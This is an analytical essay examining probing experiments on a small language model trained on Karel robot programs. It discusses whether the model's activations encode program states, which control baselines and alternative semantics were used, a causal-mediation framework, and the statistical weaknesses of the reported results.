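Neither comparison accounts for the final grid, which the model has already read. In a program of eight actions, a state two actions ahead exists at six points, and at the last of these it is the final state. The final grid also limits where the robot can be shortly before the end. Activations that contain the current state and the final grid could therefore beat a baseline that has only the current state, even if they don't represent the steps in between. A fairer baseline would receive both the current state and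 the final grid. The results show that the activations contain information about the future beyond what the current state provides, but until someone runs that comparison, they do not show that the model computes a plan of intermediate states.

### Does semantic content rise with the share of correct programs?

Semantic content and the share of correct programs are strongly correlated across the checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. In 2023, Jin and Rinard reported an R² of 0.968 for the current direction, 0.919 for the direction one action ahead, and 0.900 for two actions ahead. They concluded that learning to write correct programs was directly related to learning what programs mean. In the 2024 version, they analyzed only the second half of training. In the test with empty final grids, for example, R² ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across the three types of probe and five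 states.

These later correlations rest on very few data points. The test statistic for a correlation among n points is

t = √((n − 2) R² / (1 − R²))

One reported result has an R² of 0.594 and a p-value of 0.015. An R² of 0.594 gives that p-value with nine checkpoints, but would give about 0.009 with ten. Other pairs of values in the same analysis also fit nine checkpoints.

Both quantities rise over the second half of training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated. For example, the numbers from one to nine and their squares have an R² of 0.95, although one series is a straight line and the other a curve. The p-values don't rule this out, because they are valid only if the data points are independent, and each checkpoint is a slightly altered copy of the one before. The learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters, also falls steadily over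 this period. Many properties of a network improve as training stabilizes, whether or not they depend on each other.

Jin and Rinard checked the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted line, and found that a straight line describes the relationship well. This supports a linear relationship but does not show what causes it. Comparing changes from one checkpoint to the next would be more informative, because it would show whether a jump in semantic content coincides with a jump in correct programs. One could also train many models from different random starting points and check whether, at the same stage of training, those with higher semantic content also write more correct programs.

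*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from the Olmo 3 family through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. The model became worse at recalling values from its context, while the accuracy of a probe for those values showed no trend. The result comes from one model and one training run, but it shows that probe accuracy does not always track recall, which is a reason for caution in interpreting probes.

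The same work also tested six models on following a variable's value through Python programs. Where a model predicted the wrong value, a probe still recovered the correct one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values in the program would. The correct value was often the model's second choice, and the probe did no better than the model's own output probabilities in any of the six models. A model can therefore come close to the right answer internally and still write the wrong one, and a correlation between averages doesn't capture this difference on individual answers.

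### Replications and related experiments

The closest thing to a replication is *Latent Causal Probing*, also by Jin and Rinard. They probed the trained model on random programs of 1 to 15 actions instead of programs it had written. They also replaced each final grid with a copy of the starting grid, because the real final grid contains information about what the actions do. Probes with one or two hidden layers then reached about 48 to 58%, depending on the probe and the group of states, compared with 79.1% and 82.3% in the earlier experiment.

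Much of this drop is unsurprising. The next action is again random, as in the test with empty final grids, where the corresponding figures were 62.3% and 63.8%. Some of the programs are also longer than any in the training corpus, and the prompt now suggests, usually wrongly, that the robot ends up where it started. The lower figures therefore don't contradict the original result, but they show how much of the original accuracy depends on the model writing its own programs from a full prompt.

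There seems to be no published independent replication of the probing experiment. Walker (2024), in *Future Token Prediction*, rebuilt the task of generating Karel programs for a different purpose. At each token, Walker's networks compress the text so far into a single vector, and a small second network predicts the next eight tokens from it. Walker reports significantly better results on the coding task than with a standard next-token model. This fits the idea that information about several future actions helps in writing Karel programs, but the comparison measures only the quality of the output, so it doesn't show what the standard model represents.

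An experiment with another small language gave a much less favourable result. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on programs that assign values to variables named a to z. The model performed well, so the researchers expected its activations to encode the program state after each line. They trained linear probes on every layer to predict the value of all 26 variables, each either a digit or unassigned. The best layer's probes predicted the correct digit for 30.87% of assigned variables and the complete state in only 8.90% of cases.

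The probes and tasks both differ from those in the Karel experiment, where the linear probe was also the weakest of the three. By copying activations from one run into another, the researchers could follow specific pieces of information through the network. A transformer that can look up earlier assignments as needed gains little by keeping all 26 values in one place. A Karel model can't look up the robot's position this way, because the text never states it after the starting grid, and working it out requires combining all the actions since then.

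## Does the model hold the program state, or does the probe work it out?

A probe may predict the program state accurately because the language model has already worked out the state and the probe only has to find it, or because the probe has learned to work it out itself. In Karel, the starting grid and the actions so far determine the robot's position and direction. If the activations contained only a copy of that text, a probe could still learn from its labelled examples what each action does and run the program to get the right state. Jin and Rinard call this second explanation the syntactic-record hypothesis.

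The hypothesis also covers the "current" state, which is the state after the action the model is about to write, because a probe could read that action along with the earlier ones.

### The information is there in either case

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put the difficulty in general terms. If activations preserve everything in the text, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this precise using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

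I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property the probe has to predict, and R is the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given R. The model computes R from the text S, and computation cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If no two texts produce the same activations, R determines S, and the two quantities are equal.

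Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two texts produce the same activations, reasoning that a coincidence would be extremely unlikely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this holds for transformers with random initial parameters and remains true after training. They also found no two texts with the same activations in billions of tests on six language models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact input text from the activations.

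For Karel, this means a perfect probe would score 100% on the robot's position and direction after any action in the text. It would score the same on an untrained network, so its score would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe succeeds because the activations encode a property or only because the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because in terms of information there is no difference between the two.

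Real probes are limited, however, so their accuracy also depends on how easily they can extract the information. For example, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does. But the estimates of this information were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. They suggest that researchers define ease of extraction more rigorously, but don't attempt this themselves.

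Training made the Karel state easier to extract. In the 2023 experiment, a linear probe for the robot's direction started at 25% accuracy, no better than random guessing, and improved greatly as the model trained. The information was in the activations from the beginning, so the improvement must come from a change in how they encoded it. Training makes less difference on some other tasks. When Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech in English, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a partly untrained network and 97.2% on a fully trained one.

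Still, the form may have changed because the model started to compute states, or because it started to store the text more neatly, for example with each action in its own place. Either would help a probe, so the remaining question is whether states are easier to decode from the activations under the true semantics than under other rules that a probe could apply to the same text.

### Why random labels do not settle the question

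A common way to measure a probe's own contribution is to give it a task that the model could not have learned. In their control tasks, Hewitt and Liang assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "table" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurs. The model has never encountered these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

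| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang reduced this problem by shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real task at 97.2%.

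Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to such a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A probe based on prompting the model reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

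In Karel, random labels would remove the rules for how actions combine. Under the real rules, turnLeft always changes east to north, and a probe can learn this once and apply it in any program. If every program state had a random label, a probe working from a record of the text would have to memorise an answer for each combination of starting grid and actions, and there are 15,625 action sequences of length six alone. It would fail on new programs, but so would a probe working from activations that held the true state. The control task would therefore show a large gap in accuracy between real and random labels whether the model holds the state or the probe works it out.

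A useful control has to preserve any pattern the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will work when inserted into another run. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so they detect more than position. In Karel, a control has to preserve the effects of successive actions.

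### Changing what the actions do

Jin and Rinard preserve that pattern by replacing the true semantics with an alternative semantics, a reassignment of what the actions do. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the trained model, its programs and the recorded activations exactly as they are.
2. Reassign the effects of the actions, so that turnLeft might make the robot move, for example.
3. Run every program again from the same starting grids under the new rules, and record the new states.
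4. Train a new probe of the same design to predict the new states from the old activations.

The example from the first section shows how the labels change. The robot starts at (2,2) facing east, with an obstacle at (3,3), and the program is turnLeft, move, turnRight. Suppose the alternative semantics swaps move and turnLeft.

| After the action | True state | Alternative state |
|---|---|---|
| start | (2,2) east | (2,2) east |
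| turnLeft | (2,2) north | (3,2) east |
| move | (2,3) north | (3,2) north, obstacle ahead |
| turnRight | (2,3) east, obstacle ahead | (3,2) east |

The alternative rules are as simple as the true ones, and a list of the actions is equally useful for working out the state under either. If the activations contain only a record of the actions, the new probe should therefore do about as well as the old one. If they hold the true state, the new probe has to convert it into the alternative state, which should be harder.

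This conversion is sometimes impossible. On the same grid, the programs `turnLeft, turnRight` and `turnRight, turnLeft` both return the robot to (2,2) facing east under the true semantics. If the meanings of `move` and `turnLeft` are swapped, the first program leaves the robot at (3,2) facing south and the second leaves it at (2,1) facing south. Someone who knew only the starting grid and the true current state could not tell which alternative state was correct. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that real activations also preserve the order of the actions, but a limited probe may not be able to use that order.

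To create their alternatives, Jin and Rinard only exchanged effects that already existed in the language, because a new effect, such as moving two cells at once, might be harder to learn. They also wanted the alternative states to differ as much as possible from the true ones, to make conversion difficult.

### The flip and adversarial experiments

Jin and Rinard tested two reassignments. The flip semantics swaps only the two turns. The adversarial semantics changes the effect of all five actions.

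| Action in the program | Effect under flip | Effect under adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| move | unchanged | the robot turns left |
| turnLeft | the robot turns right | the robot turns right |
| turnRight | the robot turns left | the robot moves forward |
| putMarker | unchanged | the robot turns left |
| pickMarker | unchanged | the robot turns right |

The results below give the semantic content for the current state.

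| Probe | True semantics | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The true semantics did better in all six comparisons. The 2023 version, which used a linear probe for direction and only the adversarial semantics, gave a similar result. For states one or two actions in the past, accuracy on the alternative directions was barely above random guessing. Jin and Rinard concluded in both versions that the activations hold more than a record of the text.

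The size of the gap depends on the probe. With flip, it falls from 5.9 points for the linear probe to 2.4 with one hidden layer and 1.7 with two. With adversarial, it rises from 10.1 to 12.4 and then falls to 6.2. A stronger probe should narrow the gap somewhat under either hypothesis. The text determines the alternative states as fully as the true ones, so a perfect probe would score 100% on both, leaving no gap, whatever the model had learned. A small gap with a strong probe is therefore not evidence that the activations are only a record of the text.

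Another weakness of Flip is that swapping left and right only reflects the robot's path across the line along which it first faced. If the robot starts facing east, north and south trade places in every later state, while east and west stay the same. A probe that can read the true state and the starting direction can therefore work out the flipped state without interpreting any actions, unless an obstacle or the edge of the grid blocks one path and not the other. In random programs, the direction needs no conversion at least half the time, because an even number of turns leaves the robot facing the same way under both semantics.

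The mirror image may also explain why the flip gap is largest for the linear probe. If the robot starts facing north, mirroring swaps east and west instead of north and south, so the meaning of the current direction depends on the starting direction. A linear probe adds up separate contributions and can't represent this kind of dependence in general, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

### Two faults in the original design

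In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard identify two faults in this experiment.

**The adversarial task may be harder.** A probe for the true state can ignore the two marker actions, but the adversarial semantics changes both into turns. On average, six random actions contain 2.4 turns under the true semantics and 4.8 under the adversarial one. A probe that had only a list of actions would have twice as many turns to add up in the adversarial case, and would probably make more mistakes. The syntactic-record hypothesis therefore also predicts a gap in accuracy.

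In the test with empty final grids, where the model reads randomly generated programs, most of the gap is in direction, the feature that the extra turns make harder. For the state after two actions, the linear probe was 25.4 points more accurate on the true direction than on the adversarial one, while the gap was 3.6 points for position and 1.0 for obstacles.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the next action is random. Under the original semantics, someone who knows the robot's current direction can predict its next direction 60% of the time, because three of the five actions don't turn it. Under the adversarial semantics, two actions turn the robot left, two turn it right and one moves it, so the best guess is right only 40% of the time. In the test with empty final grids, the two-layer probe's semantic content for the state after the next action differed by 12.5 points between the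 two semantics. The difference between 60% and 40% would by itself account for about 8 of those points if position and obstacles were equally predictable under both semantics.

Early training results also point to unequal difficulty. While the model's output was still mostly unintelligible, the flip gap was close to zero, as expected if the two tasks are equally hard and the model has not yet learned the semantics. The adversarial gap, however, varied widely and was often negative. Jin and Rinard suggest that some collections of programs are easier under one semantics and some under the other.

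**The model had already seen the true final state.** The final grids in its prompts came from running programs under the true semantics, so a record of the text would include part of the answer. In the three-action example, the prompt shows the robot at (2,3) facing east. A probe for the true state after the last action could copy this from the record, and a probe for earlier states could use it to rule out possibilities. The same grid is much less helpful to a probe for the alternative semantics, because under those the robot ends at (3,2).

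The model also generates actions aimed at reaching that final grid under the true rules. For example, its programs may steer the robot around obstacles under those rules but into others under different rules. Programs drawn at random are not biased toward the true rules in this way.

The test with empty final grids removes this second fault, because the programs are random and the prompt contains no true final state. In the most useful comparison, the probes recover the state after the last action the model has read about as well as they recover the current state in the main experiment.

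| Probe | Flip gap, main experiment | Flip gap, empty final grids | Adversarial gap, main experiment | Adversarial gap, empty final grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.9 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| One hidden layer | 2.4 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.7 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The flip gap almost disappears. It is just as small for the state after the next action, at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the choice of state does not explain the drop. The two experiments also differ in who wrote the program, but much of the original flip gap probably came from the final grids and from how the model chose its actions. The adversarial gap remains large, but this test does not control for the extra turns.

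### What survives

The Flip reassignment keeps the two tasks equally difficult, but it produces almost no gap once the true final grids are gone. The Adversarial reassignment still produces a gap, but partly because it makes the task harder. The original experiment therefore does not rule out the syntactic-record hypothesis, least of all for the strongest probe.

There is still some evidence against the hypothesis. With empty final grids, the linear probe predicted the true direction after five actions 3.1 points more accurately than the flipped one. Left and right turns are equally common in random programs, so a neutral record should not favour either semantics. The linear probe's overall flip gap was under one point, but it grew during the second half of training as the model wrote more correct programs. These effects are small and come from a single trained model, and the comparable gaps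 for position were close to zero.

The adversarial gap also grew over the same period, including in the test with empty final grids, where the programs did not depend on the model's ability to write them. A fixed difference in difficulty would not necessarily produce a growing gap, but it could if training made the text easier to read from the activations. Accuracy could then rise faster on the easier task even if the model never computed a state.

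Neither fault affects the finding that training made the program state easier to extract, because that finding does not depend on the alternative semantics. Re-running the same programs under different rules is also still a sound idea, provided that the new rules are no harder than the original ones and the prompt doesn't reveal the true result. Jin and Rinard later redesigned the experiment to meet both conditions, using random programs and leaving the marker actions unchanged. In the new experiment, swapping the two turns gave gaps scattered around zero, but swapping move and turnLeft gave clearly positive gaps.

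## How can probe accuracy be traced to the training data?

Jin and Rinard describe the whole experiment as one causal system, from generating the corpus to scoring the probe, and ask how much of the probe's accuracy is due to the language model's training rather than to the probe itself. They call this latent causal probing. Most causal studies of language models change the input or the activations and observe the output. Jin and Rinard instead change the training data, at least hypothetically, and study the effect on the activations.

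### Mediators and moderators

Jin and Rinard introduce their terms with the example of an employee deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. Rain affects the decision directly, because the employee can see it, and also through the weather forecast. The forecast is a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path from the cause to the outcome and transmits part of the effect. Running late is a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of an effect, and sometimes its direction, without transmitting it. The weather doesn't make the employee late in this example, so lateness is not on any path from weather to umbrella, but the forecast has less influence on an employee who rushes out without checking it.

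The "necessary indirect effect" (NIE) measures how much of the effect depends on the path through the mediator:

NIE = E[umbrella | rain] − E[umbrella | rain, do(forecast = sun)]

E stands for the average. Suppose 80% of employees take an umbrella on rainy days, but 50% would if someone forced the weather station to forecast sun. The NIE is then 30 percentage points. If, among employees who are running late, the figures are 60% and 50%, their NIE is 10 points.

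In the more usual definition, the mediator takes whatever value it would have had under a different cause. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls this the natural indirect effect. With Z for the mediator, a for the actual cause and a' for the alternative, it is

E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, Z(a'))]

In the umbrella example, Z(a') is the station's forecast in sunny weather, which might occasionally be rain. The two definitions agree when the mediator is a trained language model and the intervention is to train it on a different corpus, because the model then has the parameters that the other corpus would have given it.

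An effect along one path can differ greatly from the overall effect. Weinberger (2019), in *Path-Specific Effects*, discusses the example of birth control pills, which raise the risk of blood clots through a chemical they produce in the blood. They also lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, which can cause clots. If the two effects cancel, the pills have no overall effect on the risk, even though they affect it along each path.

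### Three paths from the semantics to the accuracy

M is the SCM that generated the corpus, and M' is the same SCM with an alternative semantics. Jin and Rinard extend the causal graph to include training the language model, training the probe and testing the probe. In the extended graph, the semantics affects the probe's accuracy along three paths.

| Path | How the semantics affects accuracy |
|---|---|
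| Model training | It shapes the corpus, which determines the model's parameters and so its activations |
| Probe training | It determines the states that the probe learns to predict |
| Probe testing | It determines the states against which the researchers score the probe |

Only the model-training path passes through what the language model has learned. The other two paths would exist even if the activations came from an untrained network.

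Comparing an experiment that uses M throughout with one that uses M' throughout would not isolate this path. For example, exchanging the effects of move and turnLeft in both the corpus and the probe's labels only renames two actions, so the expected accuracy is the same and the overall effect is zero. If the model learns the program states, changing only the corpus should lower the accuracy, because the model then learns states that differ from the probe's labels. Changing the labels to match restores the accuracy, so the two effects cancel, as in the pills example.

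Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, explains why subtracting effects is unreliable when variables interact. In a linear system, the effect of one variable is the same at every level of another, so effects along different paths add up. But if an outcome requires both a cause and a mediator, holding the mediator at zero also removes the direct effect. Probe accuracy has a similar interaction, since the benefit of training a model under one semantics depends on which semantics the probe uses.

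Let acc(A, B) be the expected accuracy when the model's training corpus comes from A and the probe's training and test labels come from B. "Expected" means averaged over the random elements of training, such as the initial parameters. The effect along the model-training path is then

NIE(M, M') = acc(M, M) − acc(M', M)

The labels come from M in both terms, and only the language model's corpus changes. The invented accuracies below show which comparison this requires.

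| | Probe for M | Probe for M' |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on M | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model trained on M' | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The indirect effect is the difference between the two numbers in the column for M, which is 0.2. Measuring it directly requires training a second language model on M'. The mediated measurement, acc(M, M) − acc(M, M'), is the difference between the two numbers in the top row, which is 0.1, and requires only a second probe.

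Pearl notes that experiments generally can't measure a natural indirect effect, even when researchers can randomise both the cause and the mediator, because nobody can go back and observe the same person under different conditions. But researchers can rerun the training of a language model. Jin and Rinard call this prohibitively expensive for large models, though their own took only days to train, so a direct check on M' was feasible.

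### Why the test text hides the final grid

The comparison also depends on the text the model processes while researchers record its activations. In the earlier flip and adversarial experiments, the true semantics could also affect probe accuracy through the final grids in the prompt and the actions the model generated.

Jin and Rinard rule out both routes by drawing the starting grid and the program at random, and by printing the starting grid s_0 a second time where the text would normally show the final grid s_n. Nothing in the resulting text depends on the semantics, so the text and activations are the same for M and M', and only the labels differ.

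Repeating the starting grid keeps the familiar layout of two grids followed by a program. The misleading second grid probably lowers accuracy on both sets of labels, but it doesn't show the correct answer under either semantics.

### Two conditions for a valid baseline

For the mediated measurement to stand in for the indirect effect, the alternative semantics must be no harder to probe than the true one. Jin and Rinard call M' a valid baseline for M if

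- acc(M', M') ≥ acc(M, M), which can be called the matched condition because the model and the probe use the same semantics
- acc(M, M') ≥ acc(M', M), which can be called the crossed condition because they use different ones

They then prove that if M' is a valid baseline and acc(M, M) is greater than acc(M, M'), both of the following effects are positive:

- NIE(M, M') = acc(M, M) − acc(M', M)
- NIE(M', M) = acc(M', M') − acc(M, M')

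The proof takes two lines, one for each effect:

acc(M, M) − acc(M', M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M') > 0

acc(M', M') − acc(M, M') ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M') > 0

The crossed condition gives the first inequality in the top line, and the matched condition gives the first in the bottom line. Both lines end with the mediated measurement, which requires only the model trained on M.

Requiring both effects to be positive rules out the possibility that one corpus trains a better model for every purpose. Suppose a model trained on M scores 0.6 with either probe and a model trained on M' scores 0.4 with either. Then NIE(M, M') is 0.2, even though matching the semantics makes no difference, and NIE(M', M) is −0.2. If both effects are positive, each model scores higher than the other when probed for the semantics it was trained on.

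The mediated measurement can be wrong when the conditions don't hold. For example, let M' be the earlier adversarial semantics with its extra turns, which fails both conditions. Suppose the language model learns nothing about states, and every probe for M scores 0.6 while every probe for the harder M' scores 0.5. The mediated measurement is then 0.1, but both indirect effects are zero because the choice of corpus makes no difference.

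Random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, fail for another reason. They change what the probe must predict but do not define a different process for generating text. If M and M' produce the same text, training on either one's text gives the same language model, and both indirect effects are zero whatever the probe's accuracy. Jin and Rinard therefore conclude that a usable baseline must lead to a different distribution of text.

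The two-line proof above differs from the one in the paper's appendix, which contains a slip. The following check is not Jin and Rinard's. One step in the appendix replaces acc(M, M') with acc(M', M), as though they were equal, but the crossed condition guarantees only that acc(M, M') is at least as large. The invented accuracies in the table satisfy both conditions, since 0.6 ≥ 0.6 and 0.5 ≥ 0.4. The substitution replaces 0.5 with 0.4, so the appendix's proof fails for these values. The proposition still holds for them, because the mediated measurement is 0.1 and the two effects are 0.2 and 0.1.

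### Does symmetry make the baseline valid?

In their main experiment, Jin and Rinard rotate the effects of turnRight, turnLeft and move, and leave the marker actions unchanged. They argue that the two conditions must hold because M and M' are "clearly symmetric from a language modeling perspective", but they do not measure either condition. In the derivation below, which is not theirs, this conclusion holds for a swap between two actions but does not follow for a three-way rotation.

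| Action in the program | True semantics M | Swap of move and turnLeft | Rotation M' | Reverse rotation M'' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | turn right | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | move | move | turn right |
| move | move | turn left | turn right | turn left |

The names of the actions are arbitrary tokens to an untrained model, because its initial parameters are random and the corpus generator draws every action equally often. Renaming the actions consistently in both the model's corpus and the programs used for the probe therefore doesn't change the probe's expected accuracy.

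Each alternative in the table generates the true corpus with its actions renamed, so acc(M', M') = acc(M, M). Every alternative therefore meets the matched condition with equality.

For the crossed condition, take acc(M', M) and rename the actions so that the model's corpus becomes the true one. The same renaming then applies to the probe's semantics. If M' is a swap, the renaming that undoes it is the same swap, which turns the probe's semantics from M into M'. Therefore

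acc(M', M) = acc(M, M') for a swap

and the crossed condition also holds with equality.

If M' is a rotation, undoing it requires a rotation in the opposite direction. Under M', the action that turns the robot left is turnRight, so it has to be renamed turnLeft. Likewise, turnLeft becomes move, and move becomes turnRight. Applied to the true semantics, this renaming makes turnLeft turn the robot right, move turn it left and turnRight move it forward, which is M''. Therefore

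acc(M', M) = acc(M, M'') for a rotation

and the crossed condition becomes acc(M, M') ≥ acc(M, M''). In words, a model trained on the true semantics must be at least as easy to probe for M' as for the reverse rotation. Renaming alone gives no reason to expect this.

Mirroring a grid exchanges left and right, so mirroring it and then swapping the names of the two turns converts M' into M'' and leaves M unchanged. The two accuracies would be equal if the language model and the probe handled mirrored grids equally well. But the text lists the cells of each grid in a fixed order, and mirroring the grid changes that order. Because a language model processes text in one direction, it might learn one version slightly more easily than the other. The difference is probably small, but symmetry doesn't guarantee that it is zero.

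Measuring acc(M, M'') would settle the matter. It would require only a new set of labels for the existing activations and a new probe. At least one of the two rotations must be a valid baseline, because if M' fails the crossed condition, M'' meets it. The renaming argument also makes it possible to estimate both indirect effects of the rotation from models trained only on M:

- NIE(M, M') = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M'')
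- NIE(M', M) = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M')

Both are positive exactly when the probe does better on the true semantics than on either rotation.

This shortcut depends on actions being chosen uniformly at random. In programs written by people, move might be far more common than turnLeft. Exchanging their effects would then change more than the names in the text, and the two semantics might not be equally easy to learn.

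### Results with different baselines

With the rotation as the baseline, Jin and Rinard report positive mediated measurements for all three types of probe and all four combinations of states that they tested. In additional experiments, they tried two swaps, and swapping move and turnLeft gave nearly the same result as the rotation. Since a swap meets both conditions with equality, the gap in the symmetry argument for the rotation does not undermine their main conclusion.

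For a swap, the equalities above make both indirect effects equal to acc(M, M) − acc(M, M'), so the mediated measurement estimates each effect directly instead of only giving a lower limit.

Swapping the two turns gave only noise around zero. By the same equalities, training the model in a world with left and right swapped would make little difference to a probe for the true states. Even a model that tracked the state perfectly could produce this result, because the true states are easy to convert into the alternative ones, as in the earlier flip experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that the model failed to learn what a turn does.

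Jin and Rinard rightly hold that one valid baseline with a positive expected gap is enough to show that the intermediate states in the training data influence how well the probe can read them. Without that influence, the expected gap would be zero or negative for every valid baseline. A zero gap for another baseline shows only that the comparison with that baseline can't detect the influence.

A measured gap is not an expected gap, however, and trying several baselines makes it more likely that one will come out positive by chance. There are five ways to reassign the effects of turnRight, turnLeft and move, namely three swaps and two rotations. If a researcher tested all five independently, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive would be

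1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here means accepting only a 1% risk for each. Trying several probes and several groups of states also multiplies the number of tests. A researcher can also choose the baseline in advance, picking one whose states are hard to convert into the true ones.

Jin and Rinard describe their gaps as significantly positive but report no significance test, and their results come from one trained model. Even if only a tenth of the probing dataset's 500,000 samples were for testing, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be only about 0.2 percentage points, assuming independent samples. Variation between language models trained from different random starting points matters more, because acc is an average over such models, and this variation can't be estimated from one model.

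A lucky choice of baseline is a less likely explanation for the results because the rotation gave positive gaps across all the probes and groups of states, and one of the two swaps agreed with it. But these comparisons all use activations from the same model, so they are not independent replications.

### The choice of probe

The type of probe is a moderator. The semantics of Karel does not affect how many hidden layers a researcher gives the probe, so the number of layers is not on any path from M to the accuracy. However, the number of layers does affect how much of the information in the activations the probe can use. Jin and Rinard also classify the probe's learning rate, training algorithm and amount of training data as moderators.

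A badly chosen probe can therefore hide an effect. A probe that ignores the activations and always gives the most common answer would have the same expected accuracy on M and a swapped M'. A perfect probe would score 100% on both. In either case, the mediated measurement would be zero, whatever the language model had learned.

With a valid baseline, if the effect is zero, no choice of probe can make the expected gap positive. The two conditions must hold for the probe being used, but the renaming argument for swaps applies to any type of probe that has no built-in preference for particular actions. This gives researchers a reason to use larger probes. Hewitt and Liang recommended small probes because they memorise fewer random labels, but in latent causal probing the comparison with M' already accounts for what the probe can learn by itself.

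The results fit this view. The linear probe had the lowest mediated measurement in all four combinations of states. The probe with two hidden layers had the highest raw accuracy in all four, but the highest mediated measurement in only two. In one of the other two, the probe with one hidden layer had a substantially higher mediated measurement than the probe with two. More capacity therefore helps up to a point, but higher accuracy does not always mean a higher mediated measurement.

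### The size of the effect and the form of the representation

The size of the effect depends on the probe. If the measured accuracies equal the expected ones, a mediated measurement of ten points means that the language model's training contributed at least ten points for that probe and that valid baseline. The rest of the accuracy did not necessarily come from the probe. Models trained on M and M' would both learn how the text lays out the grid, that obstacles block the robot and that the marker actions never move it. This shared knowledge may help a probe, but it contributes equally to both sides of the comparison, so the measurement can understate what the model has learned.

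A positive effect also doesn't establish that the activations contain a finished program state. Suppose a model only sorts the actions it has read, recording turns in one part of its activations and moves in another. A probe for the true direction would need only the record of turns, and so would a probe for the direction after the two turns are swapped. After a swap of move and turnLeft, the probe would have to combine moves from one part with right turns from the other, which is harder. Such a model could show a positive gap when move and turnLeft are swapped and none when the two turns are swapped, the same pattern that Jin and Rinard found, without computing where the robot is or which way it faces.

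Sorting the actions this way would still reflect something about their meaning. Their names are arbitrary to the model, and the programs use them equally often and in random order, so the model could learn that two of them are turns only from their effects on the grids. A positive indirect effect is evidence that the model learned something of this kind from its corpus. Testing whether the model also combines the actions into a state would require a baseline that preserves the sorting but changes the resulting states in a way that a probe can't easily convert.

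## Which intermediate states does the training text determine?

A Karel text shows a program's first and last states but not the states in between. A model might still learn about an omitted state from a different text, because the state a long program reaches after two actions is also the final state of a two-action program. If the corpus contained that shorter program, the model could have memorised its result. Jin and Rinard call this the retrieval hypothesis, and they chose the lengths of their training programs to test it.

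### The retrieval test

Every training program has at least six actions, so no training text shows the result of a program with one to five actions. To see whether this matters, Jin and Rinard sorted the probe accuracies from *Emergent Representations* by the number of actions that led to each state.

| Actions so far | Direction, linear | Direction, two hidden layers | Position, linear | Position, two hidden layers | Random programs with no move yet |
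|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 80% |
| 2 | 47.9% | 87.3% | 71.3% | 85.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 86.8% | 64.0% | 80.3% | 51% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 87.3% | 61.4% | 77.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 87.1% | 60.1% | 74.9% | 33% |
| 6 | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.9% | 73.6% | 26% |
| 7 | 59.2% | 84.3% | 58.8% | 68.2% | 21% |
| 8 | 51.7% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 17% |

The last column is not theirs. It gives the chance that a random program has not yet included a move.

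The most powerful probe predicts direction about equally well at each of the first six depths, although only states at the sixth appear as final grids in the corpus. Its accuracy on obstacles stays between 78% and 81% across the same depths. Memorised results of shorter programs can't explain this, because the corpus has no programs with fewer than six actions. A six-action program can have the same effect as a shorter one, as when four left turns follow turnRight and move. But to use this, a model would have to represent the fact that four left turns cancel out, which is already part of the semantics.

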